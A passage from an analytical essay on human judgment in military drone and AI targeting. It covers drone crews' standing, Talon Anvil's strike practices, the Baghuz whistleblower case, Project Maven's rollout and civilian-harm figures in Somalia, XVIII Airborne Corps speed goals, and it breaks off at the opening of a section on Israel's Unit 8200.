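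The Pentagon placed the medal just above the Bronze Star, and so above the Purple Heart, which goes to troops wounded or killed in action. Criticism began the same month, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Takes Heat for Elevating Cyber Warrior Medal Above Other Honors* (2013). Chuck Hagel, who took over from Panetta two weeks after the announcement, asked the Joint Chiefs to review the medal and withdrew it on April 15. Drone crews would instead get a small device to attach to existing medals. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, which has two million members and wanted combat-only medals to rank higher, welcomed the decision. A year later, Watson adds, Hagel ordered a review of all military decorations, partly because the question of how to honor drone and cyber troops was still open.

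Hagel canceled the crews' medal but still called their work critical. Veterans' groups and members of Congress had objected that a large effect achieved in safety should not outrank personal danger, and they prevailed. The dispute is good evidence of the crews' standing with outsiders, but it does not establish whether crews saw themselves as warriors, technicians or analysts. Each self-image could lead to different behavior when a target is doubtful. Crews who think of themselves as analysts might take pride in spotting a child on the screen, while crews who want recognition as warriors might be keener to fire, though both are guesses. The medal also did not link status to kills, unlike Ukraine's later points system for drone units.

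### Whom ground controllers trusted

Some ground troops had a low opinion of the drone pilots they depended on. Political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider heard troops describe the pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" whose distance from the battlefield had cut their emotional connection to the soldiers below. Macdonald and Schneider were studying joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them.

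Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 controllers and observers from all the services, as they explain in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). In a survey experiment, they presented various combat scenarios and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft for the air strike. They used a snowball sample, in which participants lead researchers to further participants, so nobody can calculate how well the 450 represent controllers in general.

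The researchers concluded that operators on the ground saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft". They distinguished confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller might believe a drone could hit the target and still ask for a manned jet. The researchers could not find the point at which confidence becomes trust, perhaps because confidence in drones was still too low.

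The researchers found little sign that experience built trust, though they had expected it to. Controllers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did not differ significantly from the rest, nor did those who had directed armed drones in combat. On average, drones accounted for only 20 percent of the aircraft missions that respondents had controlled. Those with a higher share liked drones slightly more, but if experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 31 percent of the time (p = 0.308).

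Personal contact came a little closer to a statistically significant link with controllers' preferences, but it also missed the usual threshold (p = 0.1146 against 0.05). Controllers had met the crew beforehand 12 percent of the time with crewed aircraft and 6 percent with drones. They had spoken by phone 30 percent of the time with crewed aircraft and 13 percent with drones. Among those with more than average contact with drone crews, the share preferring drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. Macdonald and Schneider take this as a sign that better procedures could solve part of the trust problem, but the evidence is weak. Even a firm correlation would not show that meeting drone pilots changed anyone's mind, because controllers who already liked drones may have kept in closer touch with the crews.

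Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that the controllers quoted in Macdonald and Schneider's first article never mentioned experience with drones. They described drone pilots as deeply engaged, especially when watching their own side under attack. Macdonald and Schneider answered that they had asked about experience and were studying why controllers held these views, whether or not the views were fair. A later reply in War on the Rocks cited the 2017 battle for Raqqa, in Syria, where a commander reported endless demand for drones even though other aircraft were available. If trust means willingness to use something, those troops trusted drones, and the survey may have been out of date within three years.

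Drone pilots get sharp video but see the battlefield as if through a "soda straw", and the think tank CNAS (2018) argued that better drones could fix this part of the problem. A wider view would help a controller worried about fratricide, but it would do less for one who believes that the pilot does not care.

A controller who turned down a drone was also turning down its human pilot, so the study is evidence that opinions of a crew can affect the choice of aircraft. It does not show whether the same controller would believe a program that labels a building an enemy headquarters, because the controllers were not asked.

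### Enthusiasm and disappointment in the Dutch army

The Royal Netherlands Army set up an experimental unit for robots and autonomous systems in 2018, and Sofie van der Maarel and three colleagues published a study of it in 2023. At the strategic level, members of the unit found meaning and purpose in the work. The title of Intimacies of Remote Warfare's summary of the study, *That really appeals to me*, comes from a soldier who liked helping to shape the future military.

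Soldiers at the operational level were less happy. They had to use prototypes that often did not work yet, and one commander objected that "those boys in the platoon are not an experiment to me". Many had joined for the kind of action their predecessors saw in Iraq and Afghanistan. Robots seemed likely to keep them at a safe distance or behind a screen, and they wondered whether this was what they had become soldiers for. HCSS's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which summarizes two years of research alongside the unit, also describes friction in the army's plan for experiments.

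Enthusiasm among commanders can do more harm than disappointment in the ranks. During the COVID-19 pandemic another Dutch army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, unlawfully tracked Dutch citizens' opinions and behavior and used algorithms to predict them. In *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare*, Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues connect this to a general insistence that the army had to lead in "information manoeuvre". Their evidence is firmer than recollection because it comes from more than 400 released orders, minutes and emails among commanders, ministry lawyers and senior officers. The work continued even though lawyers were part of the correspondence, and Intimacies of Remote Warfare notes that the center stopped only after reporters from the newspaper NRC exposed it.

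The Dutch robotics study shows that soldiers' ideas about their job affect how they feel about new tools. Those ideas may also affect whether soldiers accept an algorithm's proposals, but this is an inference, because neither Dutch study reports whether people checked or rejected an output. The direction of any such effect is also unclear. Soldiers who resent a robot for taking them out of the fight might welcome software that finds them more targets. The same caution applies to units that take pride in innovation, such as the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. A direct test would give units with different norms the same set of proposals, some of them wrong, and count how many errors each unit caught.

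### Talon Anvil's shortcut

Talon Anvil was a strike cell, a small operations room whose staff find targets and direct aircraft to hit them. Commandos from the Army's Delta Force ran it from 2014 to 2019 under Task Force 9, the secret unit in charge of American ground operations in Syria. The New York Times described the cell in a December 2021 article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Sometimes fewer than 20 people staffed it, in three shifts around the clock. They worked from drone video, intercepted communications and tips from allied fighters, and they launched tens of thousands of the 112,000 bombs and missiles used against the Islamic State.

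In the campaign's early years, only high-ranking generals could approve strikes. Seventy-four percent of sorties returned without dropping a weapon, and the offensive began to stall. General Stephen Townsend, who took command in 2016, let commanders on the scene approve strikes. A senior official told the Times that inside Task Force 9 the authority effectively passed even lower, to the most senior enlisted Delta operator on shift.

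The cell still had to gather intelligence and assess the risk to civilians before an offensive strike, which often took hours of drone surveillance. A former member said operators were under enormous pressure to protect allied troops and keep the offensive moving, and felt hobbled by these steps. Strikes in defense of forces under imminent threat were faster because far fewer restrictions applied, and the rules covered "hostile intent" as well as actual attack. In early 2017, Talon Anvil began to label nearly every strike as self-defense, according to two former members, even when the target was miles from any fighting. They reasoned that an enemy 100 miles away might one day reach the front. The classified rules warned against using self-defense to get around the limits on offensive strikes.

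An Air Force officer who reviewed the task force's strikes found that by late 2018 it was justifying about 80 percent of them as self-defense. That figure alone does not prove abuse, since a unit that supports allies in battle will have many genuine emergencies. Stronger evidence comes from a spreadsheet in which Air Force lawyers in Qatar compared the task force's stated justifications with drone footage. The task force appeared to be adding details that would make a strike legal, such as a man with a gun, when the footage did not show them.

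Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant who had directed air strikes for special operations forces, rejected much of this in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argued that experienced sergeants are experts whom officers are right to defer to, and that a senior commander always approved strikes or delegated that power. On self-defense, he pointed out that the rules set no distance beyond which an enemy stops being a threat. A column of gun trucks closing in on friendly troops is dangerous even when it is still miles away.

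That is a fair defense of the rule, but it does not answer the allegation that operators invented facts to fit it. Bryant also cited a 2018 Pentagon review that found no direct increase in civilian casualties from delegating authority. But Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the review, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose every year the cell operated and reached ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. The Times also reported that the Pentagon had suppressed Lewis's analysis for the 2018 study, so the study's finding deserves less weight than Bryant gave it. Lewis's comparison covers all of Syria, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from Talon Anvil.

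Bryant has since become a critic of the Pentagon. According to Democracy Now!, he led its civilian-harm assessment office from 2024 to 2025, before the department dissolved it under Hegseth.

### What happened to the objections

People in and around Talon Anvil often objected. Pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs in densely populated areas, and some members of the cell declined to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. Air Force intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure phone called the red line. Senior CIA officers complained to Special Operations leaders.

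Individual refusals did little to change the cell's habits. The cell had its own armed drones, so a pilot who refused withheld only one aircraft. Analysts had even less leverage. A former Air Force intelligence officer told the Times that Delta operators pressed analysts to report weapons that would justify a strike, and asked for a different analyst if the first did not see what they wanted. Some arguments were over whether the figures on the screen were fighters or children. When an analyst said no, the question went to a colleague who might say yes, rather than to a superior who had to answer it.

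The same officer described a mission over the Syrian town of Karama in March 2017. Before dawn, a Talon Anvil operator typed to the analysts that all civilians had fled, that anyone left was an enemy, and that the cell wanted "to go Winchester", meaning to use up all the drone's weapons. A tip identified one building as a training center. Sensors suggested that an enemy phone or radio was somewhere in the neighborhood but could not narrow its location to a single block. The cell struck without waiting and called the strike self-defense. The analysts then watched women and children stagger out, and counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded. Talon Anvil acknowledged the analysts' message and moved on to the next target.

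The officer reported the strike to the operations center and never heard back. In 2021 a Special Operations official confirmed strikes on the town that killed 16 fighters but denied any civilian deaths. Satellite images show damage to the building, and local media reported between 7 and 14 people killed, but the video that could show whether civilians died is classified.

Complaints through official channels had little more success. The CIA officers' concerns reached the Defense Department's inspector general, who examined about ten incidents and judged all the strikes legal, according to a former task force officer who read the report. The Air Force intelligence officer thought leaders were reluctant to scrutinize a cell that was driving the offensive. The officer also admitted to becoming jaded and accepting civilian deaths as part of the job. Townsend strongly denied taking civilian casualties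 lightly. A senior official said that commanders removed operators who showed poor judgment and that bad strikes were rare.

The account depends heavily on anonymous officials, and on one officer in particular, but several people who worked in different parts of the war described the same habits. A former member thought most strikes killed only enemy fighters but that the operators were biased toward striking. They had trained as elite commandos, had little experience of running a strike cell, and rotated out after about four months. Their identity as operators could explain the bias, but so could inexperience and fatigue, and the reporting is not enough to tell which. Pressure to protect allies could also have contributed, even without a warrior culture. Labeling strikes as self-defense cannot fully explain the pattern, because one of the strikes that troubled the intelligence officer, on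 three unarmed men in an olive grove, took place in the fall of 2016, before the cell reportedly adopted that tactic.

### Dean Korsak and the Baghuz strike

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the operations center in Qatar, went further than the other objectors. On March 18, 2019, Task Force 9 called in an F-15E, which dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd near Baghuz, the Islamic State's last foothold in Syria, and then two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. The task force officer who ordered the strike had watched video from a standard-definition drone and seen no civilians. Staff in Qatar could see women and children on video from a high-definition drone, but they did not know a strike was coming. An early assessment estimated that about 70 people were killed.

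Korsak ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. He then tried one channel after another:

- The Air Force's criminal investigators replied that they would probably not look into it, since they usually took up civilian deaths only when there was potential for heavy media attention or similar trouble.
- In May 2019 Korsak reminded his command's chief legal officer in a memo that regulations required an investigation. He later said that his superiors never opened one.
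- That August he complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Evaluators there found the allegation "extremely credible", but one of them, Gene Tate, says that supervisors would not sign a memo alerting the authorities and that the office forced him out after he criticized it. A spokeswoman disputed Tate's account and said that the office had promptly notified Central Command.
- Two years after the strike, Korsak wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was risking retaliation by doing so.

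Meanwhile the task force had assessed its own strike and counted four dead civilians. Central Command acknowledged the strike publicly only when the Times sent it the paper's findings in November 2021. It then said the strike had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 whose status was unclear.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review, which General Michael Garrett led. The summary in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) lists 124 documents and 29 hours of video. Garrett found that allied forces were under attack, that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were present, and that the strike did not violate the rules of engagement or the law of war. He found late reports and unfinished paperwork but no cover-up, and judged the August 2019 complaint to the inspector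 general unsubstantiated. VOA reported that nobody was disciplined. Tate told the Times that those involved believed there was "no reporting," rather than delayed reporting, according to Common Dreams (2022).

Garrett had access to classified evidence that reporters lacked, and his conclusion about the ground commander may well be right. The legal standard is what a commander could reasonably have known. But Garrett examined only one strike, so his finding is little evidence of whether Task Force 9 routinely claimed self-defense. He also saw no inherent conflict in the way the military investigates civilian casualties, although in this case the unit that ordered the strike made the first assessment.

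Korsak's persistence had some effect, though it took press coverage. Besides the review, Austin ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm and a center devoted to the subject (Human Rights Watch, 2022). But a junior analyst deciding whether to report a bad strike could also read in the Times's November 2021 story that a lieutenant colonel with legal training and access to the footage had pressed his complaint for two years without getting an independent investigation.

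### A comparison case without AI

The known failures of Talon Anvil did not depend on AI. People chose the targets and wrote the justifications, and other people saw the problems and said so. If a cell that uses targeting software shows the same haste and indifference to objections, the software is not necessarily the cause. It is more useful to ask whether the software made the haste worse or the objections rarer.

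General Joseph Votel led Central Command during much of the cell's existence. In 2026 he told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, that he favors AI in target selection because his command had too few analysts and left a lot of information "on the floor". Korsak, now retired, stressed data quality, validation and human oversight to the same outlet. Faster processing could have helped where nobody had time to watch the video. But at Karama, analysts had watched the video and reported no movement in the town, and the cell bombed the building without waiting for confirmation.

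## Project Maven and the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps

The Pentagon created Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with the kind of shortage Votel described. Its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Maven began as software for spotting objects in that footage. It later grew into a platform for choosing and striking targets, which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested and helped shape from 2020.

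Manson's *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026) is the main public source on the program's early years, because the budget is classified and reporters have long been unable to get records through freedom-of-information requests. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Manson relied on hundreds of interviews. Kraus praises the book's neutrality but adds that readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view.

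### Image recognition and the Maven Smart System

Maven's first product was computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures. Developers train it on images in which people have marked the objects. The software then draws a box around anything similar in new footage and labels it, for example as a vehicle or a person. Even if it correctly labels a truck, somebody still has to find out who is driving it and whether the law allows an attack.

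Operators work with those labels in the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using public demonstrations and documents from its main builder, the data company Palantir. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A detected object appears in a yellow box. The operator confirms or corrects the label and selects the object as a target. The operator then compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, orders the attack and watches the result. A senior Pentagon official said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Palantir later added large language models, which let users question the data in ordinary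 English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Image recognition can mislead an operator by mislabeling an object, but the Maven Smart System can also affect judgment when every label is right, because it shortens the time between the label and the order to fire. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

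The system's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. When Manson did her reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor, she says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). A person still made the final decision to strike.

### Colonel Cukor's team

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved Project Maven after a demonstration in which a startup's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran the project day to day until late 2021. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had convinced him that American forces had plenty of firepower but very poor records of where to direct it. In Afghanistan, Palantir's software once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least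 20 times.

Cukor's staff used "getting Cukor-ed" to mean being told to match his hours and intensity, according to Manson in the book excerpt *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. Many on the team saw themselves as renegades inside a slow bureaucracy. Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars, arguing that only through use would the software improve and troops learn to trust it.

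Manson also reports that he told people not to break the law but did not mind so much if they broke policy. The shortcuts she describes involved getting software past cybersecurity safeguards and internal process checks, so they are not evidence that he was careless about strikes. But his staff learned from them what he would tolerate, and some of the checks they hurried past were meant to determine whether a system was ready.

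Kraus picks out harsher details from the book. One applicant, asked why he wanted the job, said he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", and the early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him a post. An influential member liked to say that people who cannot build good AI talk about AI ethics, though he told Manson he only meant that he feared badly performing AI more than unethical AI. These anecdotes are weak evidence about the soldiers who later used the software to approve targets, because they concern the people who built it and were selected by a reviewer from several years of the project.

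Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI straight to operations, the side of a headquarters that plans and carries out attacks. American doctrine gives intelligence agencies the job of vetting targets, so a tool that lets operations staff find their own targets could weaken an outside check. It wouldn't necessarily do so, because intelligence analysts still review the images that the Smart System highlights, although they work within a workflow built for the people who carry out attacks.

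### First use in Somalia

Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, and the team deployed it that December in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. The armed services were resisting Maven at the time, and the team chose Somalia partly because one of its members knew a commander there. Manson adds that a failure in Somalia would have upset fewer people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) quotes Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration work, calling the place "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

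The operators disliked the software. It judged each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off as it recognized an object in one frame and missed it in the next, which distracted people from the footage. It also marked every object it could find. The operators soon disconnected it, and Manson writes that it went effectively unused.

Maven responded by sending a contractor who knew how to monitor drone feeds. He helped the operators with their regular work and encouraged them to adjust the tool. For instance, they had to decide whether to display a detection as an outline or as a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on a man's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. That persuaded some skeptics, including the man sent to promote the software, although more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

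The operators in Somalia could refuse the tool because they could watch the video themselves. Nobody's quota depended on the boxes. A targeting cell with a hundredth of its former staff would have much more trouble switching off its software.

### The Barisha strike

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly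 disabled his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over who was in it and whether the people who attacked it had good reason to think it was a threat. They might never have noticed the vehicle without the detection, so the software gave them another decision to make during the raid. The published account leaves out how long they took to decide and what else they checked. It describes no pressure on the commander to fire beyond the danger of the raid itself.

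### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article appeared in November 2026, in The Intercept and on the website of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action. It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary, gives the figures. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

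| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Recorded deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the toll per strike is less certain than the change in the number of strikes, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a few more or fewer incidents would change that rate considerably.

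Maven could have contributed to both increases. It was meant to find more targets and speed up the work, so more strikes would be a sign of success. But other things also changed in 2017. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules and lower-level approval could by themselves explain the rise in both strikes and deaths per strike.

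The dates also complicate the comparison. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines 15 months under strict rules with nine under loose ones. Counting those nine months separately would show whether strikes and deaths had already jumped by the fall of 2017, in which case Maven could not have started the rise. The "after" period is mixed too, because the operators in Somalia disconnected the software soon after they got it and resumed using it only gradually.

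Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The article's main charge is that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, and the figures support that charge. Palantir replied that Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. One member of the Maven team has argued that Google's withdrawal from the project delayed AI on drone feeds, and that without this delay, ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived. That strike did not involve Maven. Neither statement comes with data, and the Pentagon could settle much of the argument by releasing a list of the strikes in which operators used the software.

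### Kurilla's "AI-enabled Corps"

XVIII Airborne Corps, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, commands several divisions and deploys at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops find practice targets, check them, assign them to a weapon and eventually fire live rounds. The corps also used the exercises to test the Maven Smart System.

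The first test, in August 2020, "did not go especially well" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Soldiers watched as a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target. They confirmed it, and the system sent the data to a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the target as a decommissioned tank, while Army Times describes it as an inflatable one. Passing the target from the system to the launcher took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours) in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, but less than one minute by 2024.

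*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET report, is the fullest study of how the corps reached this point. Kurilla judged the project's leaders by the efficiency of targeting rather than by a schedule of technical milestones. Probasco says this contributed to the project's success because it left the team free to change direction, and she recommends that other leaders use such "measures of effectiveness" too. In joint doctrine's terms, however, the speed of a target pass is closer to a measure of performance, because it does not measure whether the strike changed the battle or hit the right people. This matters little in an exercise, where everyone knows where the targets are, but a unit that goes to war after four years of getting faster may have had less practice at detecting its mistakes.

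Developers worked in 90-day cycles. In each cycle, they changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and their feedback shaped the next version. Engineers from Palantir sat beside soldiers and marines, taught them to use the system and noted what annoyed them. This is close to what Ding recommends in place of the waterfall method, since a soldier at Fort Bragg could expect a response to feedback within three months. One weakness of this arrangement is that if soldiers learn about a system's limits mainly from the company that sells it, they depend on that company to be candid.

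### What soldiers could correct

The 90-day cycle gave soldiers influence over the software. Some noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Others switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped, which Probasco calls justified skepticism. Early on, one soldier had told people working on the project, in cruder words, that the software didn't work. Soldiers who can say a tool doesn't work and then turn it off are in a far better position than the Patriot crews of 2003 were.

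Senior officers were also critical in public. In August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave the Smart System a "C" and said the corps would welcome anything that performed better. He also warned that such models could lead users "to the wrong conclusion", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. A grade that low from a general makes it easier for a sergeant to complain about the system. But Cogbill was speaking at a technology conference, and he may also have been telling vendors that the corps was open to competitors.

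Cogbill said the corps checks the software's accuracy every 90 days. Observers watch as analysts agree or disagree with the software's labels, such as "tank," and the results go to the developers. Each round gives the corps a new baseline to compare with 2020. Before 2003, by contrast, Patriot crews never received the Army's test findings about the system's errors.

All of these examples concern freedom to criticize the software. A soldier who reports that snow is confusing an algorithm is helping to give the commander a better tool, which the commander wants. It is harder to delay a strike that the commander wants by objecting to the target, and neither Probasco's study nor Cogbill's remarks include an example of a soldier doing so. The corps may have handled such objections well, but an exercise against an inflatable tank would give nobody a reason to raise one.

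Probasco's sources also make her study more likely to turn up successes. She and her colleagues interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon office that ran Maven, and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and they watched one exercise. Most interviewees had taken part in the program. They spoke without attribution, which probably made it easier to complain, and some complained about red tape and about soldiers who looked down on contractors. But the study was designed to learn how the corps had built the system so that others could copy it, not to find analysts who had disagreed about a target and been overruled.

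Manson did find one soldier who gave a contrasting account. According to GZERO Media (2026), an Army artillery targeter was skeptical of the software at first but came to accept it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them. He may have learned from long experience that it was reliable, or he may have stopped checking. His account mentions no pressure from a superior, so it is better evidence of a drift toward automation bias than of command pressure. It also shows that soldiers' early skepticism can fade once the software works most of the time.

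### A thousand decisions an hour

The corps's best-known achievement is targeting efficiently with a small staff. Probasco writes that XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. More than 2,000 people supported that cell, which has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders then hoped to use the system to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target.

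At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people would have

20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of review time for each one. For 2,000 people, the same sum gives 7,200 seconds, or two hours.

No one has reported a unit working at this rate. A thousand targets an hour is a goal, and Probasco does not claim that the 2003 cell handled that many. The calculation also assumes that everyone in the cell reviews targets all the time, but some people would have to run communications, match weapons to targets and brief the commander. If ten of the 20 did those jobs, the other ten would have 36 seconds for each target, or 18 seconds if two people had to check each one. Many of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell surely never reviewed targets either, so the estimate of two hours per target is far too high for 2003.

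Supporters of Maven would object that the old staff spent most of their time on drudgery. Cukor said in 2026 that before such software, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If he is right, two hours of staff time included about 216 seconds of analysis. Provided the software did all the gathering, 72 seconds would give staff a third of the time they used to have for analysis, not a hundredth. His percentages are a recollection, but his point is reasonable. War Room, an Army War College outlet, quotes an officer from another headquarters, I Corps, who says that the Smart System halved the time staff spent processing data and left them free "to think". Whether they get to think depends on whether the commander uses the time saved to review the same number of targets for longer or to ask for twice as many.

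The 1,000-decision goal takes the second course. It protects judgment in one way, because rejecting a target counts as much as approving it. An analyst measured this way loses nothing by rejecting a target, unlike one whose cell has to produce a daily list of targets. But the goal discourages analysts from taking more time, even on the hard cases that most need it. Ten minutes spent on a doubtful building would use up the time for eight other decisions.

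Cogbill used the phrase "1,000 decisions an hour" differently, according to AFCEA, as his name for the 90-day checkups in which observers test the algorithms against the analysts' answers. Perhaps the corps measures its accuracy while practicing to reach that rate. That would be sensible, as it could show at what speed the analysts begin to miss errors, but the corps has not published any such results.

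After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. The software was not ready for snow or tanks, so the team had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on new satellite images. By May the corps was regularly passing locations to the Ukrainians. It called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had joined the war. On some days it passed 70, and on the busiest day 267. The busiest day averaged about 11 an hour, roughly a ninetieth of the later goal, which also counts rejected targets. The Ukrainians, not the corps's analysts, made the final decision to fire.

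Other officials describe Maven's progress in terms of volume and speed. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision, went through 40 percent more imagery in a year. A speaker quoted by The Cipher Brief said that the speed of the program's models was the best measure of its year, and that delays had fallen by 80 percent. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000.

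General Christopher Donahue, who succeeded Kurilla at the corps and expanded its support for Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". An ambitious officer who listened to these leaders would conclude that they notice speed, though none of this amounts to an order to approve bad targets.

### Accuracy and spread

The published accuracy figures are older and much scarcer. In US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew. These figures measure object identification, such as telling a truck from a tree, not how often strikes hit the wrong target. People would still have had several chances to catch a mistake before a strike.

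If 20 reviewers shared the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each would get 50 proposals an hour and have 72 seconds for each one. At 60 percent accuracy, about 20 of those 50 would be mislabeled, and a reviewer who kept finding errors that often would probably stay alert. With better software that got only one label in 50 wrong, each reviewer would see about one error an hour and could easily start clicking "accept" out of habit.

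The 2024 percentages are almost certainly out of date. Manson reports that the first models were right less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, so the software had already improved a great deal by 2024. CSIS writes that the Smart System has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the people responsible for Maven have not published a newer percentage. NGA promises "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number in its description. A single average would not help an operator much anyway, because accuracy changes with terrain, weather and the type of object, as the soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm had learned from using it.

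The system has spread well beyond the people who developed it. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, counted 20,000 active Maven users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. In the same speech he repeated the 20-versus-2,000 comparison and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. CSIS estimates that the Smart System had about 80,000 users by 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO has bought a version, every US combatant command has licenses, and American forces used the system in the 2026 war on Iran.

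XVIII Airborne Corps had years of exercises, engineers working beside its soldiers, and an accuracy check every 90 days. I Corps introduced the system in six weeks. A new headquarters can get the software and the speed targets almost at once, but its analysts need time to learn when the labels are likely to be wrong. A count of users does not show how many have had that time.

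## Israel's Unit 8200 and the approval of targets in Gaza

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence division, which intercepts phone calls and messages. Before 2023, it developed software that later proposed targets in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers had to do fast targeting in a war, whereas XVIII Airborne Corps practiced it mostly in exercises. They started within hours of the attack of October 7, 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240. Some of these officers have told journalists that they checked little before approving a strike. The army rejects much of what they say.

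### Sariel's "human bottleneck"

In earlier campaigns in Gaza, Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and ten days in 2021, according to intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023). +972, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, worked on this investigation and a later one with its sister site Local Call.

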